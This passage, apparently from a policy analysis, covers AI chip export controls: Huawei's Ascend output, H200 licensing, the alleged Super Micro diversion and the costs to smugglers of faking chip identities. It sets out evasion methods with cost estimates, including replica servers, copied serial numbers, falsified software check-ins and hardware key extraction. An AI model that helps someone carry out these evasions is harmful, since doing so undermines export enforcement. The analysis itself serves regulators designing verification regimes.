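- 430,000 910Cs, which use the stockpile and smuggled HBM
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

Together they are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of NVIDIA's output. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million AI processors. Its revenue forecast of about $12 billion for them works out to only $8,000 each, less than the January price of even a 950PR. Either large customers pay much less than the reported prices, or Huawei will sell fewer chips, or the revenue forecast is out of date.

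The bank Mizuho expected Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascends in 2025, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Epoch AI's later estimate is close to that, at 800,000. Forecasts for later years depend mostly on memory supply. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China supplies would raise that to 11 million, although Epoch AI calls a flow that large implausible. Even an optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production would raise output to only 12–18 million in 2030.

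Huawei's rivals will add some supply. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*), but it competes with Huawei for SMIC's capacity and also needs HBM. A buyer who needs many 950DTs may therefore have to wait. DeepSeek alone plans to deploy at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia (The Straits Times, *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*), which is half of this year's estimated output.

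### How close Chinese chips are

Analysts who compare individual chips find that Huawei is falling further behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and forecast that the gap would reach seventeen times by 2027. Epoch AI has a similar forecast, and expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. NVIDIA's manufacturer, TSMC, can fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area, and NVIDIA can also use larger packages and more advanced memory.

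Huawei argues that customers should compare whole systems. Its SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascends, while NVIDIA's standard rack links 72 GPUs. Huawei has also brought forward the launch of its next chip, the 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter, and says each new generation will roughly double performance. *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」* (田) reports that the chief scientist of Huawei's semiconductor division says CUDA matters less than it did two years ago. It also reports that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese firms to hold 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030.

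The market-share forecast is weak evidence that Huawei's chips perform nearly as well as NVIDIA's, because Washington and Beijing have both kept NVIDIA's products out of China. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend now outsells NVIDIA in China but concedes that each chip is weaker. The argument that Huawei can compete by linking many chips into one system is stronger. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive at the system level, but notes that distant chips in a SuperPoD have to share parts of the network, and that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how much this slows the chips.

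Chinese developers' choices may be the best guide to whether Ascends can replace smuggled chips. These developers already run models on Ascends at scale, but they still seem to prefer NVIDIA for training. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwells. Ascends are therefore a real alternative to smuggled chips for running models, but a poor one for frontier training.

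### H200s that neither side will move

The legal route to American chips opened in December 2025, when President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of what NVIDIA shipped to US customers or reduce the supply available to them, buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips. The US also charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the country on their way to China. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

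Beijing then became the main obstacle, because it doesn't want Chinese companies to depend on American chips. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, officials told companies in July that they could get permission to buy a limited number of Nvidia chips for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. They also told companies to prefer Chinese chips for running models. Several large internet companies have each received about 10,000 Nvidia chips. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval in November.

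NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The halt may have changed little. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already largely refused to accept deliveries.

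Chinese companies can still buy weaker NVIDIA products that comply with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards at a combined list price of over $35 billion, or about $11,700 each. These cards probably compete more with the 950PR for running models than with smuggled Blackwells for training.

### What the AI Overwatch Act would change

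The AI Overwatch Act is in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports that the act aims to stop NVIDIA and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If the president signs the bill in December 2026 and the period starts then, it will last until at least June 2028.

The ban would not remove any lawful supply. NVIDIA asked to sell Blackwells to China, but the Trump administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The president can reverse the current policy in a day, but the Act would make it law, so only Congress could change it.

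The January version of the bill also required licences for certain advanced chips, with notice to Congress before approval, as with major arms sales. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) says this would give Congress a formal way to block sales. If the final text keeps this procedure and applies it to the H200, restarting those sales could be slow even if NVIDIA and Beijing both wanted it.

The White House has added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The provisions could help answer the objection that BIS's November rule on remote access exceeds the agency's legal powers.

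NVIDIA and AMD argue that overly broad restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They may be right over a decade, but in the next 18 months Huawei can't meet even its existing demand, so more orders would mostly raise its prices.

### The ceiling on smuggled chips

A smuggled H200 does the work of two Ascend 950DTs. With their servers, two 950DTs cost $94,600, and running the second one for four years costs another $20,000. A buyer who can get 950DTs should therefore pay no more than about $114,600 for the H200. A B200 replaces five 950DTs, and the same calculation gives a ceiling of about $308,000.

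Recent asking prices are close to this ceiling. A source cited by CNA said that sellers in mainland China wanted over 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, or $112,500 per chip. That was three times the price a year earlier. The match is partly luck, because it depends on the assumed server and running costs. A university paid less in October, buying two H200 cards without a server for 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

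Blackwell servers were on offer for over 20 million yuan, or $375,000 per chip if they also hold eight chips. That is above the $308,000 ceiling and more than five times the B200's legal price, while Epoch AI found that smuggled chips in general sold for 1.5 to 2 times the legal price. Buyers who want to train models may accept this because Ascends would do less useful work for them, or because they can't get enough Ascends at any price. However, these are single offers, and buyers may not have paid these prices.

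The ceiling would fall if the alternatives improved:

| Alternative to smuggling | Cost per H100-equivalent-year | Most a buyer should pay for a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 950DT at today's price | $44,900 | $308,000 |
| 950DT at its price before this year's increase | $35,500 | $238,000 |
| 960DT, if it is twice as fast and costs the same to buy and run | $22,400 | $140,000 |
| Lawful H200 at an assumed $40,000, including server and tariff | $20,000 | $122,000 |

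One way Chinese output could double is for Huawei to make twice as many of its current chips. This would add another 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, almost twice the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. If one in four of the extra units replaced a smuggled one, smuggling would fall by 220,000 units, or 46% of the 2025 total. If the extra supply also reversed this year's price increase, the ceiling on a B200 would fall by $70,000.

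Or Huawei could make the same number of chips, each twice as fast. Total computing power would be the same as if it had doubled the number of chips, but buyers would need half as many chips, servers and buildings for the same work, so the ceiling would fall by $168,000. Officials watching Huawei should therefore pay more attention to the 960DT's price and real performance than to the number of chips shipped.

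Releasing the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have a similar but faster effect on the ceiling. It would also give China about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascends Huawei is expected to make this year, which is a large drawback for a measure meant to reduce smuggling.

None of these changes would make decoys unaffordable. Even at the lowest ceiling in the table, a smuggler who buys a B200 for $70,000 has about $52,000 left for transport, bribes, hiding and profit, and a $3,000 decoy would use only 6% of that. Cheaper 950DTs could not eliminate that margin. Even if Huawei gave away the 950DT and its server, the assumed running cost would still come to $13,300 per H100-equivalent-year, slightly more than the cost of a B200 bought at its full lawful price. More Chinese chips would reduce the number of buyers who need smuggled ones, but for those who still do, the risk of exposure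 limits a decoy's value far more tightly than Huawei's prices do.

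## What decoys and transplants cost

The cost of faking a chip's identity depends on what ties that identity to the chip. A label costs very little to imitate, and a serial number reported by the owner's software costs little more. Faking an identity tied to a secret key in the hardware could cost anywhere from a few hundred dollars per chip to more than the chip itself.

As with the smuggling methods that Yang studied in the Philippines, part of the cost is fixed and part grows with quantity:

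Cost per chip = X / N + v

X is the evader's one-time cost, N is the number of chips it covers, and v is the extra cost per chip.

### The Super Micro indictment

The most detailed public account of decoys is an indictment that a federal court in Manhattan unsealed in March 2026. It accuses three men of diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1. The details below are allegations, although one of the three men has since pleaded guilty.

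In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says two of the men worked for the manufacturer. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. The third, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was an outside broker and "fixer". Prosecutors don't name the manufacturer, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

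Liaw and Chang allegedly told Company-1's executives which servers to order, and Company-1 ordered them as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. To get the orders approved inside the manufacturer, Liaw, Chang and Company-1's executives supplied false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

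Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If each server held eight chips and cost $300,000 to $560,000, in line with the lawful prices quoted earlier, $2.5 billion would buy about 4,500 to 8,300 servers and $510 million about 900 to 1,700. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* mentions only "hundreds of servers". That seems too low for the whole scheme, since even the $510 million of servers would then have cost over half a million dollars each.

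To account for the missing servers, the group allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. The replicas were on display when the manufacturer's auditors came in August 2025, and some were there again when the Commerce Department inspected in December. Before the December inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

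The alleged scheme relied on people as well as replicas. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it bought. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), citing the indictment, reports that the auditor was off-site during one audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Sun provided photos and videos of the staged servers instead.

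Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November that it had also been investigating the company and complained of limited cooperation, which Super Micro disputes.

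### What a replica costs

Prosecutors' press releases don't include a price for the replicas. A replica contains none of the chips that make a real server expensive, so $1,000 to $5,000 is a reasonable guess. Each replica stands in for eight chips, so the cost is $125 to $625 per chip. At these prices, 5,000 replicas would cost $5 million to $25 million, or 0.2% to 1% of what Company-1 spent on real servers.

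The cost per chip hardly falls with quantity, because every missing server needs a replica. An evader can save money by using the same replicas twice, as the group allegedly did in August and December. For example, if a front company had two warehouses, each missing 1,000 servers, and inspectors visited them in different months, 1,000 replicas would be enough for both. Same-day inspections would double the number needed, but the cost would still be at most $625 per chip.

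The cost of replicas is therefore unlikely to stop anyone smuggling $70,000 chips. The risk of exposure is a bigger obstacle, and it grows with quantity in two ways.

Making, labeling, moving and guarding thousands of replicas takes many people. If each person who knows about the scheme has a 2% chance per year of giving it away, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10% with five people and 33% with twenty. The alleged Super Micro scheme involved company executives, brokers, a logistics firm and at least one cooperative auditor.

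Second, random testing catches a site with many replicas much more easily than one with a few. If nearly all the servers are replicas, trying to switch on one at random is usually enough. It's unclear how convincing the replicas in this case were, since at least one of the auditors allegedly didn't look at them in person.

Boxes also made the deception cheaper. A boxed server needs no electricity or network connection, and an inspector who accepts that it is "in storage" has no reason to expect it to work. An authority could remove this advantage by requiring every server to be running within a fixed time after delivery, or by letting inspectors choose which boxes to open.

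### Why decoys paid

Company-1 needed replicas to keep buying. As its purchases grew, the manufacturer's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to the same summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. A failed audit could have stopped the next delivery within days, while prosecutors brought charges 29 months after the scheme allegedly began in October 2023.

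The formula for what a decoy is worth gives a rough idea of the stakes. Company-1's purchases averaged about $312 million a quarter. Suppose the group made a 10% profit and would have needed two quarters to find another supplier, so that losing Super Micro would have cost it about $62 million. If replicas cut the chance of that from 50% to 10% each quarter, they were worth $25 million a quarter. At $400,000 per server, Company-1 was buying about 780 servers a quarter, so the most a replica could have been worth was

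d_max = $25,000,000 / 780 ≈ $32,000

per server, or $4,000 per chip. The profit and both chances are guesses. But even if the true value were only a tenth as large, it would cover a replica that cost $1,000 to $3,000.

The earlier examples, based on typical enforcement in 2024 and 2025, gave an expected loss from exposure of only $70 to $700 per chip. This case is different because the supplier was checking and could refuse to sell. Many more suppliers will soon have a reason to check, because under its November rule BIS expects them to know who their buyers' customers are. If suppliers hold back shipments whenever they find a gap, decoys will become more valuable to the front companies that buy from them.

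Using replicas also increased the legal risk. Prosecutors charged all three men with conspiring to defraud the United States, which carries up to five years in prison, on top of an export-control charge that carries up to 20. Sun's plea included a count of conspiring to obstruct justice, which was not among the charges announced in March. It isn't clear how much the fraud or obstruction charge depends on the replicas, but a recording of people relabelling fake servers would make it hard to claim that the real ones had been lost by mistake. A smuggler who lets chips stop responding leaves no such evidence.

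### Copied serial numbers

An evader can also put a copied label on a real server. In his 2025 testimony to the House Science Committee, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies cited a December 2024 report by The Information that smugglers had duplicated the serial numbers of servers they had bought and resold.

A working stand-in would pass a test that a replica fails, as long as the inspector reads only the label. Borrowing one might cost little. A server with eight H100s earns about $1,900 a week at $1.40 per chip-hour, so its owner might want roughly that much, or about $235 per chip, to lend it out for a week's inspection. Borrowing works only if the evader knows when the inspectors are coming. For a surprise visit or a daily electronic check, the stand-in has to be there all the time.

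Copying a serial number creates a risk that inventing a machine doesn't, because the same number can turn up in two places. If a customer in Shenzhen asked for a repair under a serial number that was supposed to be in Malaysia, the request could expose the Malaysian front company. NVIDIA also says it provides no service or support for diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). The buyer in China therefore has to do without support or use repairers who won't report the number.

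A central registry makes such contradictions easier to find. IAPS expected that combining one with location verification would make faking locations at scale much harder, and probably impractical for most non-state evaders. That seems too optimistic when numbers are weakly bound to devices, because a registry that catches invented and duplicate numbers still won't catch a genuine number that appears only once, on the wrong device.

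### Serial numbers reported by software

An electronic check-in adds little to the evader's costs if software on the owner's machine supplies the serial number, because the owner can change what the machine reports. Fleet Intelligence gets the serial numbers of Hopper chips this way.

Adding a timed location check doesn't fix the problem. Without a key in the chip, a quick reply shows only that some machine is near the server, and an ordinary computer in the right city could send that reply.

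The cost of false reporting is mostly fixed. If two engineers, each paid $200,000 a year, need three months to produce believable reports, the fixed cost X is $100,000, which is $200 per chip for 500 chips and $20 per chip for 5,000. Keeping the reports believable would take more work, but one technician at $50,000 a year would add only $10 per chip per year at the larger site. These figures are assumptions, and an experienced team might need less time.

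The only related price IAPS gives is for faking GPS signals, which it says can cost as little as $200. IAPS generally considers methods that rely on what a device reports about itself probably good enough against someone who is very worried about getting caught, such as a closely supervised international company, but not against someone with a moderate or strong reason to cheat. A smuggler who can sell a $70,000 chip for twice that price has a strong reason to cheat.

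For large quantities, false reports could cost around $20 per chip, compared with $125 to $625 for replicas. Replacing site visits with check-ins would therefore make a large diversion cheaper to hide. An authority should use check-ins in addition to visits, so that the evader has to pay for both replicas and false reports. At the higher estimates for a site with 500 missing chips, the two together would cost $825 per chip.

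That cost is still well below the $4,000 ceiling in the Super Micro example, so a large front company with a valuable supplier could afford it. But it is slightly above the $700 per chip that a front company might have lost under ordinary enforcement. Checks that trust the owner's software can therefore discourage some evaders, even though the checks don't cost much to beat.

A transplant onto an older GPU would be more convincing because the temperature and power readings would be genuine. A used H100 with three years left is worth about $14,600 by the earlier estimate, but its owner could recover much of that by renting it out, so the net cost of the transplant might be small.

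False reports are risky mainly because they stay on record, so an investigator who becomes suspicious can go back through months of them. Readings from hundreds of invented chips may be too regular, or may not match the site's electricity bill. An inspector can also compare the list of reported chips with the machines in the racks. One failed comparison might cast doubt on every report the site has sent, including the accurate ones.

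### Secret keys in the hardware

A secret key raises the cost of a decoy because a copied serial number is no longer enough to answer the verifier's challenge. As long as the key stays in the chip, no cheaper device can answer the challenge in place of a missing B200.

The evader can still keep some genuine chips behind, send the rest to China and hope that the verifier checks only those that stayed. Each chip kept for this purpose costs its full price. If a front company keeps a share f of its chips, and each costs P, the money tied up in genuine chips for every chip diverted is

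P × f / (1 − f)

With B200s at $70,000 each, a company that keeps half of its chips and diverts the rest ties up $70,000 in kept chips for each one it diverts. Five random checks would all land on kept chips only 3% of the time. If it keeps 90%, ten random checks would miss the diversion 35% of the time, but the company would tie up $630,000 per diverted chip.

A real cloud company can earn much of this money back by renting out the genuine chips. A shell company with no data centre can't, so this method is far too expensive for it. The method also fails if the verifier checks every chip every day. It works best if the company chooses which chips to present, because the company then needs to keep only as many as the verifier asks to see. The verifier should therefore choose the chips, and do so without warning.

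An evader who copied the key would avoid the cost of keeping genuine chips. Researchers have shown that someone who holds the hardware can sometimes extract keys that were meant to stay inside it. How much this matters for chip tracking depends on whether the evader must repeat the extraction for every chip.

### One chip at a time, or a whole product line

Suppose first that each chip needs separate work in a laboratory. The equipment costs $500,000, the work costs $5,000 per chip, and the process ruins one $70,000 chip in twenty, which adds an average of $3,500 per chip. X is then $500,000 and v is $8,500.

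Now suppose someone finds a design flaw that affects every chip in a product line. Finding it costs $5 million, but exploiting it costs only $50 per chip. All of these figures are invented, because no reliable public price exists for either kind of attack on AI chips. The table shows how the costs change with quantity.

| Chips diverted | Cost per chip with separate work on each | Cost per chip with a shared flaw |
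|---|---|---|
| 100 | $13,500 | $50,050 |
| 1,000 | $9,000 | $5,050 |
| 10,000 | $8,550 | $550 |

Exploiting the shared flaw becomes cheaper than working on each chip separately at about 530 chips. If a false identity is worth at most $4,000 per chip, working on each chip separately never pays. Exploiting the shared flaw pays from about 1,270 chips.

A key that takes $8,500 of work to copy each time is a good binding, even though an expert can break it, because a smuggler would do better to let the chip go silent or choose another route. A design that nobody has broken yet may be worse. If it has a flaw that can be exploited on every chip, the cost of a false identity could fall without warning from thousands of dollars to almost nothing. An engineer comparing two designs should therefore consider the cost of a second successful attack as well as the first.

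Whoever finds a shared flaw might also sell it to other smugglers. If those smugglers used it on 100,000 chips in total, the $5 million search would add $50 per chip, bringing the total cost to $100 per chip. Small front companies that could never pay for the search could then afford to buy the flaw. But investigators are likely to learn about the flaw sooner if many smugglers know it, so a finder who wants to use it for years has a reason to keep it private.

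The search can also fail. If only one attempt in four finds a usable flaw, the expected cost of a success is $20 million, and an evader with a ceiling of $4,000 per chip needs to divert about 5,060 chips to break even. This probably rules out most private smugglers. But a state-backed developer buying 10,000 smuggled B200s at twice the lawful price would spend $1.4 billion on chips, and $20 million is less than 2% of that. It may also already employ people who can do the work.

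### How long a flaw lasts

A flaw is worth less to an evader if the chipmaker can close it quickly. An evader who diverts 500 chips a quarter will use a flaw on 4,000 chips if it lasts two years, at a cost of $1,300 per chip. If the chipmaker closes it after six months, the evader will have used it on only 1,000 chips, at $5,050 per chip. An evader who expects a fast repair therefore has less reason to look for a shared flaw.

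A software update might fix some flaws, but others would be in the chip itself and would last until the next generation of chips. An update also can't take back keys that evaders have already copied. The verifier has to stop accepting those keys, and it may not know which ones were copied.

In the worst case, the verifier would have to stop trusting the whole product line. By the earlier estimate, about 2 million Blackwells may already be outside the United States and China. Most of their owners are honest, but none would be able to prove a chip's identity electronically, so the authority would have to go back to inspections. At eight chips per server, it would have 250,000 servers to inspect. If an inspector could check 100 a day, one full count would take 2,500 inspector-days, or about ten inspectors working for a year.

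A chipmaker with NVIDIA's revenue could afford that, but BIS would struggle to do it with its present enforcement budget. It would also bring the evader's costs back to those of a label or a replica, because inspectors could check only serial numbers. An authority that plans to rely on keys should decide in advance who would carry out such a count and who would pay for it.

Until the verifier learns of the flaw, the evader's main risk comes from people and site visits. A copied key passes the electronic check, so the verifier may see nothing wrong for years. But an inspector who opens the server can see that the device inside is not a B200. If visits are likely, the evader also needs a convincing decoy, which adds the cost and risks of a replica.

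### Costs by grade of binding

Copying a measured physical trait would cost more than copying a key, but how much more is unknown. The table lists this alongside the costs of the weaker bindings.

| Binding and method | Fixed cost | Cost per chip | Main risk to the evader | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, with a non-working replica | Low | $125–$625 | An inspector switches one on, or someone involved talks | Use documented in an indictment; costs estimated |
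| Label, copied onto a borrowed server | Low | About $235 for each week of inspection | A surprise visit, or the same number in two places | Use reported by the press; cost estimated |
| Serial number reported by the owner's software | About $100,000 | $20–$200, including the fixed cost | Stored reports that don't match the site | Estimated |
| Hardware key, with genuine chips kept behind | None | $70,000 if half of the B200s stay, before any rental income | Checks on randomly chosen chips | Estimated from a reported price |
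| Hardware key, copied one chip at a time | $500,000 in the example | $8,500 in the example | Ruined chips, or an inspector who opens the server | Unknown; example figures invented |
| Hardware key, copied through a shared flaw | $5 million in the example | $50 in the example | The chipmaker closes the flaw or rejects the keys | Unknown; example figures invented |
| Measured physical trait | Unknown | Unknown, but higher than for a key | Unknown | Unknown |

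## The stage at which substitution becomes cheapest

For most evaders, substitution becomes the cheapest route only after investigators follow up on chips that do not report, large rentals need a licence, and untracked chips have run short. It can become the cheapest much sooner for a company that places large repeat orders with a supplier that sends auditors.

A tracking regime can pass through five stages:

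1. Paperwork and rare inspections. Exporters screen buyers, and someone occasionally visits a site to count machines.
2. Voluntary check-ins. Customers can install software that reports their chips, but lose nothing if they decline.
3. Mandatory check-ins with little follow-up. Customers have to install the software, yet hardly anyone investigates a chip that stops reporting.
4. Silent chips followed up, and large rentals licensed. Investigators contact the owners of silent chips quickly, and a Chinese company can't rent a large cluster abroad without US approval.
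5. The same, with few useful legacy chips left and front companies that cost a lot to replace.

### Between stages 2 and 3

US check-ins are now between stages 2 and 3. In December 2025, Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* described NVIDIA's location check as an optional update. The coming requirement for foreign neoclouds still has no start date or stated penalty, so a neocloud can't tell what it would lose if its chips stopped checking in.

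The Chip Security Act might not bring the regime to stage 3. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, says the draft would allow inspections or company attestations, which are only a company's own statements, in place of location signals. If the Commerce Department accepted either instead, the checks could stay at stage 1 even with the Act fully in force.

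The tracking mandates are probably technically feasible, since NVIDIA is about to require a tool that it says verifies location. The chip industry's trade association has called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing. It is less clear that the Commerce Department will choose the strict option.

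Controls on rentals are ahead of check-in requirements, since the November licence rule already belongs to stage 4. Chinese AI companies tried to secure overseas capacity before the rule arrived, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). If they can't get licences, many will look for physical chips when the rule's grace period ends in February. At that point, a chip that doesn't check in will probably still attract little attention, so the rule is likely to increase plain smuggling before it increases the use of decoys.

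### A worked example

Suppose a front company diverts 1,000 chips a quarter. If the missing chips stop responding, an authority has a 50% chance of exposing the company each quarter. If decoys replace them, the chance is 10%. These numbers are invented, but diverting 1,000 chips a quarter is realistic. By Epoch AI's count, Hao Global, a Texas front company, got 1,776 H100s to China in about eight months, or roughly 670 a quarter. By the earlier estimate, Company-1 in the alleged Super Micro scheme bought about 6,000 chips a quarter.

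The most a decoy can be worth per chip is

d_max = F × (0.5 − 0.1) / 1,000

where F is what the owners lose if an authority exposes the company. If F is $1 million, the ceiling is $400 per chip. If F is $20 million, it is $8,000.

The table compares these ceilings with the cost of different decoys. The last column shows how large F must be before each decoy is worth its cost.

| Decoy | Cost per diverted chip | Pays if F is $1 million? | Pays if F is $20 million? | F needed |
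|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chip kept behind | $30,000 | No | No | $75 million |
| Copied hardware identity, $5 million spread over 500 chips | $10,000 | No | No | $25 million |
| Copied hardware identity, $5 million spread over 10,000 chips | $500 | No | Yes | $1.25 million |
| Non-working replica, for inspectors | $125–$625 | At the lower costs | Yes | $0.3–1.6 million |
| False software reports, for check-ins without a hardware key | $20–$200 | Yes | Yes | $50,000–$500,000 |

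Keeping a real chip behind never pays in this example, unless the company can rent it out.

With a ceiling of $8,000 per chip, the front company recovers the $5 million spent on a copied identity after diverting 625 chips, which takes about eight weeks. With a ceiling of $400, it would have to divert 12,500 chips, which would take over three years. If the company has a 10% risk of exposure each quarter, it would last ten quarters on average, so it would probably be shut down before recovering the money.

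However, if check-ins rely on the owner's software, false reports are financially worthwhile even for a front company that costs only $1 million to lose. In this example, the hardware key is the evader's main obstacle because the company is cheap to replace.

### What a decoy is worth at each stage

The 50% risk assumes that somebody follows up on silence, which nobody does reliably yet. The next table applies the same formula to all five stages, again with invented risk figures. For stages 1 and 2, the risk without decoys is close to the 3.5% per quarter estimated from past cases.

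| Stage | Quarterly risk without decoys | Quarterly risk with decoys | Ceiling if F is $1 million | Ceiling if F is $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paperwork, rare inspections | 3% | 1% | $20 | $400 |
| 2. Voluntary check-ins | 3% | 1% | $20 | $400 |
| 3. Mandatory check-ins, little follow-up | 6% | 2% | $40 | $800 |
| 4. Silence followed up, large rentals licensed | 50% | 10% | $400 | $8,000 |
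| 5. Legacy chips gone, costly front companies | 50% | 10% | No front company is this cheap | $8,000 |

Stage 2 adds nothing to the value of a decoy, because a smuggler can decline the software. At stage 3, half of the ceiling comes from inspections, as before, and the other half from the limited follow-up on missed check-ins. Faking the check-ins is therefore worth $20 per chip to the cheap front company and $400 to the expensive one. If missing a check-in had no consequence, faking one would be worth nothing to either company, however easy it was.

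Decoys meant to fool inspectors can be worth buying much earlier. A front company with $20 million to lose might buy cheap replicas at stage 1, and they are worth far more to it if its supplier is attentive. Company-1 allegedly showed replicas to the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, months before NVIDIA presented Fleet Intelligence. By the earlier estimate, each replica was worth up to $4,000 per chip, ten times the stage 1 ceiling in the table. An authority that waits for mandatory check-ins before looking for decoys will miss the buyers most likely to use them.

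### The routes side by side

Even when a decoy is better than silence, it is a poor choice if the evader can get the same computing power more cheaply without smuggling a tracked chip. Suppose an evader wants to add 10,000 H100-equivalents a year in a single cluster, which takes 1,000 B200s a quarter. Assume that smuggled chips cost twice the lawful price, F is $1 million through stage 4 and $20 million at stage 5, and a decoy costs $500 per chip. That $500 is the price of a copied identity spread over 10,000 chips, and is also within the range for a replica.

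The table gives the cost per H100-equivalent-year. Each amount after a plus sign is the sum of the expected loss from exposure and the cost of any decoy, divided by the 7.5 H100-equivalent-years that a B200 delivers. E marks figures based on a reported price and the lifetimes, running costs and margins assumed earlier. J marks judgements, which include every figure for stages 4 and 5 because nobody has yet run such a regime.

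| Route | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting B200s abroad | $16,400 (E) | $16,400 (E) | $16,400 (E) | $24,400 if hidden from BIS (J) | $24,400 if hidden from BIS (J) |
| Smuggled legacy H100s | $19,600 (J) | $19,600 (J) | $19,600 (J) | $19,600 (J) | Too few left (J) |
| Smuggled B200s that go silent | $22,500 (E) + $4 (J) | $22,500 (E) + $4 (J) | $22,500 (E) + $8 (J) | $22,500 + $67 (J) | $22,500 + $1,333 (J) |
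| Smuggled B200s with decoys | $22,500 (E) + $68 (J) | $22,500 (E) + $68 (J) | $22,500 (E) + $69 (J) | $22,500 + $80 (J) | $22,500 + $333 (J) |
| Huawei 950DTs | $44,900 (E) | $44,900 (E) | $44,900 (E) | $44,900 (J) | $44,900 (J) |

The figure for hidden rentals extends the earlier example of an operator that secretly rents out 1,000 B200s, and gives the operator a 15% chance each year of losing $100 million. The H100s have three years of use left and cost twice their calculated value outside China.

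For this evader, renting is cheapest for the first three stages, and legacy H100s are cheapest at stage 4. Decoys become the cheapest route only at stage 5, at about $22,800 against $23,800 for letting the chips go silent. Stage 5 is unlikely to come before 2030, because H100s could still be worth running in China until then and many newer exempt chips will last longer.

The ranking between routes is less certain than the ranking between silence and decoys. Sellers in China were recently asking as much as $375,000 for a Blackwell, or about $53,800 per H100-equivalent-year. If buyers pay that much, Huawei's chips are cheaper than smuggled ones for anyone who can get them. But silence and decoys both involve smuggling the same chip, so its price doesn't affect the choice between them.

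An evader who only runs finished models doesn't need all its chips in one cluster, and substitution may never become its cheapest route. Fourteen unlinked data centres, each just below the rental limit, could lawfully supply all 10,000 H100-equivalents at every stage.

### Why large, repeat buyers cross first

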